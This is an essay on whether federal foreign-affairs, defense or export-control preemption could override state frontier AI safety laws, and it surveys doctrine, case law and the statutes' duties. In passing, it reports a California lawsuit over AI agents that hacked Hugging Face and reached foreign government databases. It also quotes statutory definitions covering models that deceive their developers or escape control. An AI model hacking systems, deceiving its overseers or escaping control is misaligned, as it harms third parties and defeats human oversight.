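# Foreign affairs, defense and export-control preemption of state frontier AI laws

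## The question and the rules of preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The doctrine applies to subjects such as airline fares and car airbags, and it could also displace frontier AI statutes, the state laws aimed at developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such statutes. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their central elements.

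The federal government opposes much of this state activity, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The question is whether the department, or a developer, could get a state frontier AI law struck down by arguing that it intrudes on foreign affairs, national defense or export control.

A developer challenging a state frontier AI law could fairly argue that states should not regulate the most capable models because federal officials already treat them as a security matter. On June 12, 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, the administration used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to one of its models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. But showing that the federal government treats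 a subject as its own is not enough to meet a legal test for preemption. Courts apply several such tests, and a challenger has to prove quite different things under each.

### The Supremacy Clause and the kinds of preemption

Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, the laws Congress passes under it, and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and it binds state judges to follow them. Regulations have the same force when an agency issues them under authority that Congress granted. Any of these overrides a state law that conflicts with it.

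Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly overrides state law. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, Congress reduced federal control of airlines and barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services", as the Institute for Law & AI explains. When state attorneys general later tried to police airlines' fare advertising, the Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that the act barred them from doing so.

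The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and as of late October 2026 Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI rules, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. A bipartisan draft bill in the House includes a preemption clause. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and in exchange would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models. ArcaMax reported that state laws on the use or deployment of models would survive, though a document from a sponsor's office singled out the state frontier safety laws. If Congress enacted that text, most of the harder questions about foreign affairs and defense would matter much less,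 because judges could decide preemption by reading the clause.

Impossibility preemption applies when nobody can comply with both the federal and the state rule. The Supreme Court gave the standard illustration in *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963). If federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil, and California admitted only those with at least 8 percent, no grower could lawfully sell an avocado in California. The Court rejected the impossibility claim because Florida growers could comply with the actual rules by leaving the fruit on the tree until it passed California's test. A challenger therefore cannot establish impossibility by showing only that complying with both rules takes extra work or expense.

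Obstacle preemption is a looser test, under which a state law can be preempted even if a company could obey both it and federal law. The state law need only stand in the way of what the federal law is meant to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. Honda could have installed one without breaking any federal rule, but federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices and phase them in. The Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would defeat that choice. The outcome of an obstacle claim depends heavily on how broadly a judge describes the federal purpose, so these claims are easy to bring but hard to predict.

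Field preemption displaces all state law on a subject, even law that agrees with the federal rule, when federal regulation fills that subject or the federal interest in it is dominant. Nuclear power is the usual example. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court treated the radiation safety of nuclear plants as a federal field but upheld California's freeze on new plants, because it accepted that the state was worried about the cost of unsolved waste disposal. A court's definition of the field can decide a case before the court examines the details of the state law.

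The last kind is dormant foreign affairs preemption, under which courts strike down a state law because it intrudes on foreign policy, even where the federal government has not acted. In the leading example, Oregon let heirs living abroad inherit only if their home countries met certain conditions, and its judges had begun passing judgment on communist governments to decide who could inherit. The Supreme Court barred this practice in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968).

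A challenger to a state frontier AI statute in 2026 cannot argue express preemption until Congress acts, and impossibility preemption would require a specific federal command that a state duty contradicts. That leaves the obstacle, field and dormant foreign affairs theories, which give judges the most discretion. The lack of an express preemption statute also explains the government's present strategy. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that the Justice Department's task force for challenging state AI laws relies on litigation and executive power without a preemption statute behind it, so creating the task force does not by itself preempt any state law.

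### The presumption against preemption

Courts usually start a preemption case with a presumption against preemption. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), the Supreme Court said it would assume that Congress did not mean to supersede the states' "historic police powers" unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". In practice, if a federal statute can be read two ways and one reading leaves the state law standing, the judge adopts that reading.

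The presumption against preemption is a guess about what Congress intended, and the Court drops it where it makes little sense. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it held that judges should not use the presumption to read an express preemption clause, because Congress has already said that it means to displace some state law. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), a challenge to Washington State's safety rules for oil tankers, it refused to apply the presumption because the state was regulating in an area with a long and significant federal presence.

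*Locke* helps explain why the presumption against preemption is weak in foreign affairs. States have long regulated health, safety and local business, but they have little history of conducting relations with other countries, so judges have less reason to assume that Congress wanted to leave them room. The Court had gone further in *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), a case about Pennsylvania's registration of foreign nationals, writing that federal power over foreign relations must be "left entirely free from local interference". Later opinions are less sweeping. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), which concerned a Massachusetts law penalizing companies that did business with Burma, the justices left open whether the presumption applied and held that the state law would fall even if it did. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), they stated the presumption in full but still struck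 down three of the four immigration provisions before them.

The presumption against preemption does not help with dormant foreign affairs preemption, because there is no act of Congress to interpret and so no congressional intent to presume. Courts in these cases tend to ask instead whether the state law falls within a traditional state responsibility, meaning a subject that states have long regulated.

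How a judge describes a frontier AI statute therefore matters a great deal. A state's lawyers would call it a safety and disclosure law for companies doing business in the state, which is a very traditional use of state power. The challenger would call it a law about catastrophic risks from a strategic technology too new for any state tradition to exist. Both descriptions are accurate. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug-labeling case, favors the state because the Court said that the presumption against preemption depends on the historic presence of state law and does not require the absence of federal regulation. *Locke* favors the challenger if a court sees tanker traffic as the better comparison. The challenger's novelty argument seems weaker than the state's argument from tradition, at least where the state duty is a familiar one such as reporting an accident, because states have long applied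 old duties to new products. The novelty argument gets stronger as a state moves from requiring information to deciding what a developer may build.

### What the Constitution assigns to each side

Article I, section 8 of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy and regulate commerce with foreign nations. The foreign commerce power underlies modern export controls. Under Article II, the president commands the armed forces, makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and receives foreign ambassadors. Advocates of federal control over frontier AI often start from these provisions and the framers' arguments for them. In *Kevin Frazier Testimony*, a statement to a House Judiciary Committee hearing, Frazier drew on Hamilton and Madison in *The Federalist* and linked AI's threats to national security and economic stability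 to the question of who should regulate frontier models.

No clause of the Constitution grants a general power over "foreign affairs" or "national security", so judges infer those powers from the ones it does list. Article I, section 10 also lists things the states may not do. A state may never make a treaty or join an alliance. Without the consent of Congress, it may not tax imports or exports beyond what its inspection laws require, keep troops or warships in peacetime, make an agreement with a foreign power, or go to war unless it is invaded or in imminent danger.

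A frontier AI statute does none of the things section 10 prohibits. It regulates companies, involves no agreement with a foreign government, and does not tax exports. Defenders of state power also argue that the framers would not have needed to list particular prohibitions in section 10 if the federal powers in section 8 already shut the states out of everything that touches foreign countries. Opponents reply that section 10 covers the most dangerous acts and was never meant to be complete, and the Supreme Court did not treat it as complete in *Hines* or *Zschernig*. The textual argument is a good reason to read those cases narrowly, but it has not persuaded the Court to abandon them.

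The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. The most important of these are the police powers, the states' general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. Congress has no such general authority and must base each law on a specific power granted by the Constitution.

States also have a role in defense. Article I, Section 8 lets them appoint militia officers and train the militia, and governors today command the National Guard unless the president calls it into federal service. *Stress-Testing State Power* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, contrasts growing state assertiveness, including over the Guard, with a modern history in which the federal government led on national security and courts deferred heavily to it. The militia clauses would not authorize a state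 to regulate AI developers, but they make it hard to argue that the framers excluded the states from defense entirely.

### Foreign policy and national security

Lawyers often treat foreign policy and national security as the same thing, and a challenger to a state law has good reason to. Foreign policy is the country's dealings with other governments and their nationals, such as treaties, sanctions, trade negotiations and diplomatic positions. National security is the protection of the country from grave threats, whoever poses them. A domestic extremist who uses an AI model to attack a power grid creates a national security problem that involves no foreign government. A dispute with France over film subsidies is a foreign policy matter, but it poses no grave threat to the country.

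The overlap between foreign affairs and national security is large and has grown. In *Federalism and the New National Security* (Harvard Law Review, 2025), Deeks and Eichensehr note that diplomacy has always been part of managing security threats, because many begin abroad. They argue that competition with China and Russia has since led the United States to view its foreign relations mainly in terms of security, and to treat the economy as part of security. The first Trump administration declared that "economic security is national security".

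If economic strength counts as national security, then nearly any state law that costs an AI company money affects national security, and so does a state's tax code. A rule that voided every state law affecting national security would therefore have no clear limit. Deeks and Eichensehr accept that courts should strike down some state measures against China and Russia, but they urge judges to use the narrowest preemption theory available, partly because broad language would intrude on the states' traditional responsibility to protect their own citizens.

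The distinction also affects what evidence a challenger needs. Dormant foreign affairs preemption grew out of cases about offense to foreign governments and interference with diplomacy. To show that a California reporting rule has disturbed American foreign relations, a challenger would need evidence such as a foreign government's complaint or a negotiation that the rule has complicated. Proof that a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon would not be enough, though it shows that the subject is grave. Claims based on defense or a particular security statute do not require diplomatic harm, but they need support in the war powers or in what Congress enacted.

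### Where the courts stand

Press and legal reporting through mid-November 2026 shows no court ruling on a foreign affairs, defense or export-control challenge to a state frontier AI law. The closest litigation concerns a different kind of law, a Colorado statute on discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* notes that the department's motion was the administration's first move in court against a state AI law.

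National security played only a minor part in that case. xAI argued mainly that Colorado was violating its freedom of speech, though Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law* (2026) reported that the company also cited federal warnings that a patchwork of state rules could harm national security. The Justice Department relied on equal protection. The court did not rule on the merits. All the parties asked it to pause the case because the legislature might rewrite the law, and a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties in the meantime. Colorado passed a narrower replacement in May. The department's choice of ground is weak evidence of how it rates a foreign affairs claim, because equal protection is a natural basis for challenging a law about discrimination but not one about catastrophic risk.

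A frontier developer can raise preemption as a defense when a state sues, without bringing its own case. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July cyberattack by the company's experimental AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reported that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance law, which apply to any business. The state also describes unauthorized access to foreign government databases holding health information, so even an ordinary consumer-protection suit can involve foreign affairs. New York may provide a more direct test of preemption. Its RAISE Act takes effect on January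 1, 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general has set up a team to enforce it.

### The order of the tests

The analysis starts with what the state statutes require, because a duty to publish a document and a power to block a model's release raise very different conflicts. It then turns to the dormant foreign affairs claim, which requires no federal enactment, and to whether the president's own AI policy can displace state law without Congress. The next questions are whether state laws obstruct federal security statutes, whether national defense is closed to state regulation, and whether state disclosure duties conflict with export controls on releasing technical information to foreign nationals. Lawsuits and state laws on climate change offer the closest comparison for local rules with worldwide effects.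 If more than one ground for preemption is available, a judge must still choose among them and decide how much of the statute is preempted. The answer may change for state laws stricter than those now on the books.

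## What the state frontier AI laws require

California enacted the first frontier AI statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

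New York and Illinois followed California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the original text with one that closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), which the site last checked on November 10, still gives the effective date as January 1, 2027.

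Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. At the signing, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", Capitol News Illinois reported. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its safety-framework and audit duties start a year later.

Much of the state laws' wording is identical. California's legislative findings open by declaring that the state "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation", and the findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) open with the same sentence about New York. The three definitions of catastrophic risk also match almost word for word, so a court's reading of one would be a natural starting point for interpreting the others.

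### Who the laws cover

All three statutes define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

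A startup that crosses the computing threshold with $200 million in revenue must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework. The attorney general can't collect the main civil penalties from it, because all three states apply those penalties only to large developers. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

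### What developers must do

The central duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the company manages catastrophic risks. The ten topics it must cover include the point at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards the company then applies, the risks from using models inside the company, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model).

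The developer chooses the content of its framework, and no state official approves it. The developer may loosen the framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, but it breaks the law if it does not follow the framework it has published.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report includes basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Companies can meet these requirements with the safety documents they already publish with new models, if those documents contain the required information.

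Other information goes to the state in confidence. Large developers send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
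- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

This definition is narrower than the name suggests. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be reportable. A hack by AI agents, like the one behind California's suit against OpenAI, would not automatically be reportable.

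| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers |
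| Transparency report at release | All frontier developers; more from large ones | Same | Same, with large developers' summaries in machine-readable form |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
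| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Disclosure statement and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
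| Clause yielding to federal contracts | Yes | No | No |
| Clause yielding to federal preemption | Yes | No | No |
| Federal rules can replace state duties | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the federal rules also require audits |

The whistleblower sections protect employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A protected employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. In California, once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's negotiators dropped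 whistleblower protections and third-party audits from the final act.

New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement, the closest thing to a license in any of the three laws. Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. They must also pay a share of the program's running costs.

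The filing must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The New York office may ask for more information, but the section gives it no power to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules, and it may consider adding reporting and publication duties, so the act could become more demanding without a new vote in the legislature.

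### Bills in other states

Michigan's bill is stricter in some respects and has stalled. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would cover developers that had trained a model with at least $5 million of computing power and had spent at least $100 million on their models in the previous 12 months. They would have to publish a risk report at least every 90 days and hire an auditor every year. If a company's activities presented an "imminent critical risk", the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, a power that none of the three enacted statutes spells out.

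A committee reported Michigan's HB 4668 in September 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills*. The latest action listed in LegiList's *HB 4668* is a March 19, 2026 referral to the House Committee on Communications and Technology. The duties in the introduced text were to begin on January 1, 2026.

The Massachusetts proposal got further. In October 2025 a joint committee sent the Senate Committee on Ways and Means a frontier AI bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025). By summer 2026 the Senate's much larger economic development bill included a frontier AI chapter. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a July 23 floor amendment, would have amended that chapter, then still pending, to require a published risk report. PYMNTS's *Anthropic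 Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that the Senate proposal would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk every four months, and that Anthropic split from other technology companies over it.

New York may also tighten its law. Another Senate bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require the state office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 1, 2028. Developers would then no longer decide entirely for themselves what their frameworks contain.

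### How the laws define catastrophe

The harms named in the enacted laws matter for the preemption tests. All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

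The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing "a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon". The second is acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is escaping the control of its developer or user.

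The weapons clause covers a subject that federal security agencies also work on. The cyber clause leaves out attacks in which a human hacker directs the model throughout. Michigan's bill would cover any cyberattack that a model conducted or assisted, if the harm was large enough.

The statutes describe these dangers as matters of public safety. SB 53's findings mention hacking and biological attacks alongside consumer protection and public trust, but not foreign policy or defense. In all three laws, "national security" appears only in provisions that protect information.

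### Foreign countries and international standards

None of the three statutes names a foreign country or treats developers differently based on nationality. A company in Paris or Hangzhou whose model operates in New York has the same duties there as a company in San Francisco. Some state measures of a different kind do single out foreign models.

Each framework must describe how the developer approaches or handles "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statutes do not name a standards body or require any particular standard, so a developer could explain that it relies on American standards and why.

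An unenacted Illinois bill would tie state law more closely to foreign law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would let a developer satisfy the state's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety rules. SB 315 has no such provision.

Only one provision of California's frontier AI act deals with the choice between international and federal rules, and it favors the federal ones. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the act's definitions each year and to consider thresholds in both international standards and federal law. The department must align with a federal definition where doing so is consistent with the act's purposes.

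### Where the laws yield to federal authority

SB 53 states that it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal entity and a frontier developer, or "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The preemption clause changes little, since the Supremacy Clause would produce the same result without it.

The contract clause limits the state law further, because a term in a government contract does not normally have the force of a federal statute. If a Defense Department contract forbade a developer to publish anything about a model it supplied, the developer could argue that SB 53's publication duties did not apply to that model. The state could reply that the word "strictly" requires more than inconvenience.

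New York and Illinois left out both clauses but kept another of California's limits, which excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer therefore does not have to treat the armed forces' lawful use of its model as a catastrophic risk under any of the three laws.

In California and New York, the state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that opts in satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty by meeting the federal standard, and violates state law if it falls short. New York also requires copies of the reports sent to federal authorities.

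In Illinois, compliance with federal rules can substitute for compliance with the whole act, but only if those rules also require independent audits. A guidance document can qualify, so a federal reporting scheme would not have to come from Congress.

All three laws are severable, meaning that if a court strikes down one part, the rest can survive.

### Confidential and security-sensitive information

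A developer may redact its published documents, without first asking the state, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Michigan's bill would let the attorney general inspect the unredacted version on request, which the enacted laws do not provide for.

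The redaction clauses cover what developers publish. They don't mention the incident reports and internal-use summaries that go to state offices. Both are exempt from public-records requests. California and Illinois must limit access to internal-use material to staff with a "specific need to know", and New York limits it to authorized personnel. None of the three laws restricts access by citizenship or requires a security clearance.

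State officials may pass incident reports on to federal agencies. Before sending a report to anyone, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" national security risks, while in New York that step is optional. Each state will also publish periodic reports on incidents, which must leave out anything that would compromise national security.

The Illinois audits expose more of a developer's information than the other duties do. Auditors can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, as well as any other material they reasonably need. To protect national security or its own secrets, the developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

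### Reach beyond the state

SB 53 applies to any "person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" above the threshold, and has no clause limiting it to models built or used in California. New York's act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState suggested that this limit may help the act survive legal challenges.

New York's territorial limit excludes few companies in practice. A developer based in Texas that trains its models in Arizona is covered once a model operates partly in New York. Illinois uses similar wording for its disclosure statement but sets no territorial limit on its framework or reporting duties. Developers also post their frameworks and transparency reports on public websites, where people in any state or country can read them.

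Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard", because advanced developers will operate in those states and nationwide. The same rules cover foreign companies but not foreign governments, at least in New York and Illinois. Both states define a "person" as an individual, business or other nongovernmental group, so their laws would not cover a ministry that trained its own model.

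## Whether a state AI law intrudes on foreign policy

The Supreme Court has used dormant foreign affairs preemption to strike down a state law only once, in *Zschernig v. Miller*. It had upheld a very similar law about twenty years earlier, and much of the argument about the doctrine concerns whether the two decisions are consistent.

### Two inheritance cases

Alvina Wagner, a Californian, died in 1942 and left her estate to four relatives in Germany. California let people living abroad inherit only if their own countries let Americans inherit on equal terms, and Wagner's relatives in California argued that the Germans therefore had no claim. The federal government, which had taken over the Germans' share during the war, argued that California had intruded on foreign affairs by using its inheritance law to win rights for Americans abroad.

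In *Clark v. Allen* (1947), U.S. Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas called this objection "far-fetched". California had made no agreement with a foreign government, and no treaty covered the personal property at issue. Douglas wrote that the law would have "some incidental or indirect effect in foreign countries", but so would many state laws that nobody thought unconstitutional.

The Oregon law in *Zschernig* set more conditions. An Oregon resident died in 1962 without a will, and the only heirs lived in East Germany. They had to prove that East Germany gave Americans equal inheritance rights, that Americans could receive money in the United States from East German estates, and that their government would not confiscate what they inherited. If foreign heirs could not prove all three and nobody else qualified, the property went to the state.

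For years, Oregon's judges had to assess foreign governments to apply these conditions. They ruled against a Czech claimant after remarking that officials in communist countries do not always describe conditions there accurately. They accepted a certificate from the Polish ambassador after considering the U.S. government's attitude toward Poland at the time. They ruled against Bulgarian heirs because Bulgaria's national bank, though it regularly licensed payments abroad, could refuse one on a "whim". When a lawyer asked a California judge to hear argument on the law, the judge replied, "No, I won't send any money to Russia."

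In *Zschernig v. Miller*, Justice Douglas (1968), writing for six of the eight justices who took part, concluded that the Oregon law, as the state's courts applied it, had more than an incidental effect abroad and carried a "great potential for disruption or embarrassment". He did not overrule *Clark*. He said that case had concerned only the words of a statute, whereas the Court could now see how judges applied such words.

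There was little evidence of actual harm. Bulgaria had complained to the State Department that its citizens were having trouble collecting American estates, some of them in Oregon, but the Justice Department told the Court that it did not contend that Oregon's law unduly interfered with foreign relations. In 1968 the Court found an intrusion anyway. The federal government's view had not controlled the 1947 case either, in which the government argued unsuccessfully that California had intruded on its powers.

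Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that the East German heirs should win, but only because he read a 1923 treaty with Germany as protecting them. He thought the Court should have decided the case on the treaty without reaching the constitutional question. On that question he would have sided with Oregon, because he believed states may legislate within their traditional competence, even if that has incidental effects on foreign relations, unless the law conflicts with a federal policy or the Constitution expressly forbids it.

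Harlan also called the majority's fears speculative. He found no evidence that a state judge's remarks had provoked a diplomatic protest, and he read Bulgaria's complaint as an objection to the inheritance laws themselves. He added that state courts routinely evaluate foreign legal systems. For example, under a uniform act on foreign judgments, they refuse to recognize a judgment from a country whose courts are not impartial.

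Harlan seems right that the two cases are hard to reconcile. If a state may insist on equal treatment for its citizens abroad, it needs some way to check that they receive it. But Douglas's distinction is now law, so a state AI law can survive a challenge when it is new and fail after officials have applied it for some years.

### The two tracks in *Garamendi*

The Supreme Court first explained how the two justices' positions might fit together in footnote 11 of Justice David Souter's majority opinion in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). The Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance in that case because the law conflicted with presidential policy.

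Souter wrote that field preemption might be the right doctrine if a state simply took a position on foreign policy with "no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility", whether or not the federal government had acted. If a state instead acted within its traditional competence but affected foreign relations, he thought it might make sense to require a conflict with federal policy. The stronger the state's interest, the clearer or more substantial that conflict would have to be.

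Both halves of the footnote contain the word "might", and the Court needed neither to decide the case. Lower courts have followed it anyway because it is the fullest guidance they have. In practice, a challenge to a frontier AI statute under the footnote depends mostly on whether the law addresses a traditional state responsibility. If it does, the challenger has to show a real conflict with federal policy, and the dormant doctrine is of little help.

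### The Ninth Circuit's test

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Montana and seven other western states, has done the most to develop the footnote into a test courts can apply. In *Von Saher v. Norton Simon Museum of Art* (2010), it struck down a California law that gave people more time to sue for art looted in the Holocaust era. The court found no direct conflict with federal policy but held that the dormant doctrine preempted the law.

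California argued that it was regulating stolen property, which states have always done. The judges looked instead at the law's "real purpose", which they concluded was to compensate Holocaust victims. Cases under the law would often have required state courts to review how foreign nations had handled reparations, so the judges held that California had intruded on the federal power to make and resolve war.

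Two years later an eleven-judge panel considered a California law that let heirs of "Armenian Genocide" victims sue on insurance policies from 1875 to 1923. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung AG* (2012), Judge Susan Graber wrote for a unanimous court and drew a two-part test from footnote 11. A state law falls if a challenger proves both that it has no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility and that it intrudes on the federal government's foreign affairs power.

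The Armenian law failed the first part because it was not "a neutral law of general application". It covered only certain old policies sold in Europe and Asia, and it singled out victims of particular foreign events. The legislature's findings confirmed that aim. It failed the second part because it took a side in an ongoing diplomatic dispute and required judges to decide whether people had fled the Ottoman Empire "to avoid persecution". Graber cited Turkey's retaliation against France only two months earlier over a French bill on denial of the genocide.

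In a footnote, Graber declined to say how courts should determine a statute's real purpose when its findings and scope do not make it apparent. A challenger who claims that a state has hidden a foreign policy aim behind an AI law's safety language would have to persuade a court to answer that question.

A law of this kind can survive if its wording is neutral. After *Von Saher*, California extended the deadline for suits over stolen art without singling out the Holocaust. The Ninth Circuit rejected a dormant foreign affairs challenge to the new version in *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation* (2013).

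The court also let a city take sides in a foreign dispute. In 2013, Glendale, California, put up a statue honoring the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery, according to its plaque. Opponents sued to have it removed. In *Michiko Gingery v. City of Glendale*, Judge Kim Wardlaw (2016) wrote that cities have long used monuments and proclamations to express views on world events. The opponents said that Japanese officials disapproved of the statue, but did not allege that this had affected relations between Japan and the United States or that the federal government had complained.

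Wardlaw stressed that Glendale had not changed anyone's legal rights or duties. That reasoning would not help California defend SB 53, which imposes duties on companies and penalizes violations, but her demand for specific evidence of harm to diplomatic relations would help the state a good deal.

### Montana's TikTok ban

The doctrine's most prominent recent use involved Montana's 2023 ban on TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The ban set a penalty of $10,000 for each violation. TikTok and a group of users sued, and in *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), Judge Donald Molloy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana blocked the ban before it could take effect.

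Molloy found that the challengers were likely to win on several grounds. The ban probably violated the First Amendment because it burdened more speech than necessary, and it probably violated the Commerce Clause too. It also conflicted with a federal review of TikTok then under way at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body that examines foreign purchases for security risks. Deeks and Eichensehr note that he rejected the claim that a federal sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, displaced the state law.

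The judge applied the *Movsesian* test to the foreign affairs question. Montana called the ban a consumer protection law, and the legislature had placed it in that part of the state code. But the preamble accused the Chinese government of espionage, and the ban would lapse if TikTok were sold to an owner from a country not on the federal list of foreign adversaries. The state's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, had told lawmakers that China was using TikTok as "an initial salvo" in a war it considered inevitable. The legislature had also passed a general data privacy law, which made it harder to believe that the TikTok ban was about privacy.

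Part of Molloy's reasoning could threaten many state safety laws. He wrote that stopping a national security threat is not a traditional state responsibility, and he relied on *Hines v. Davidowitz*, a case about registering foreign nationals. Taken literally, his statement would make any state law suspect if its purposes included preventing a terrorist attack.

Molloy did not go that far. Montana's lawyers had compared the ban to a state law against terrorism, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana accepted that such a law could be valid because its real purpose would be to protect residents from violence. Molloy wrote that terrorism is "not by definition a foreign concern beyond the reach of state law". Montana's comparison failed because the state had banned one company over its ties to one country. A state could quote the terrorism passage to defend a law about AI-assisted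 weapons or cyberattacks.

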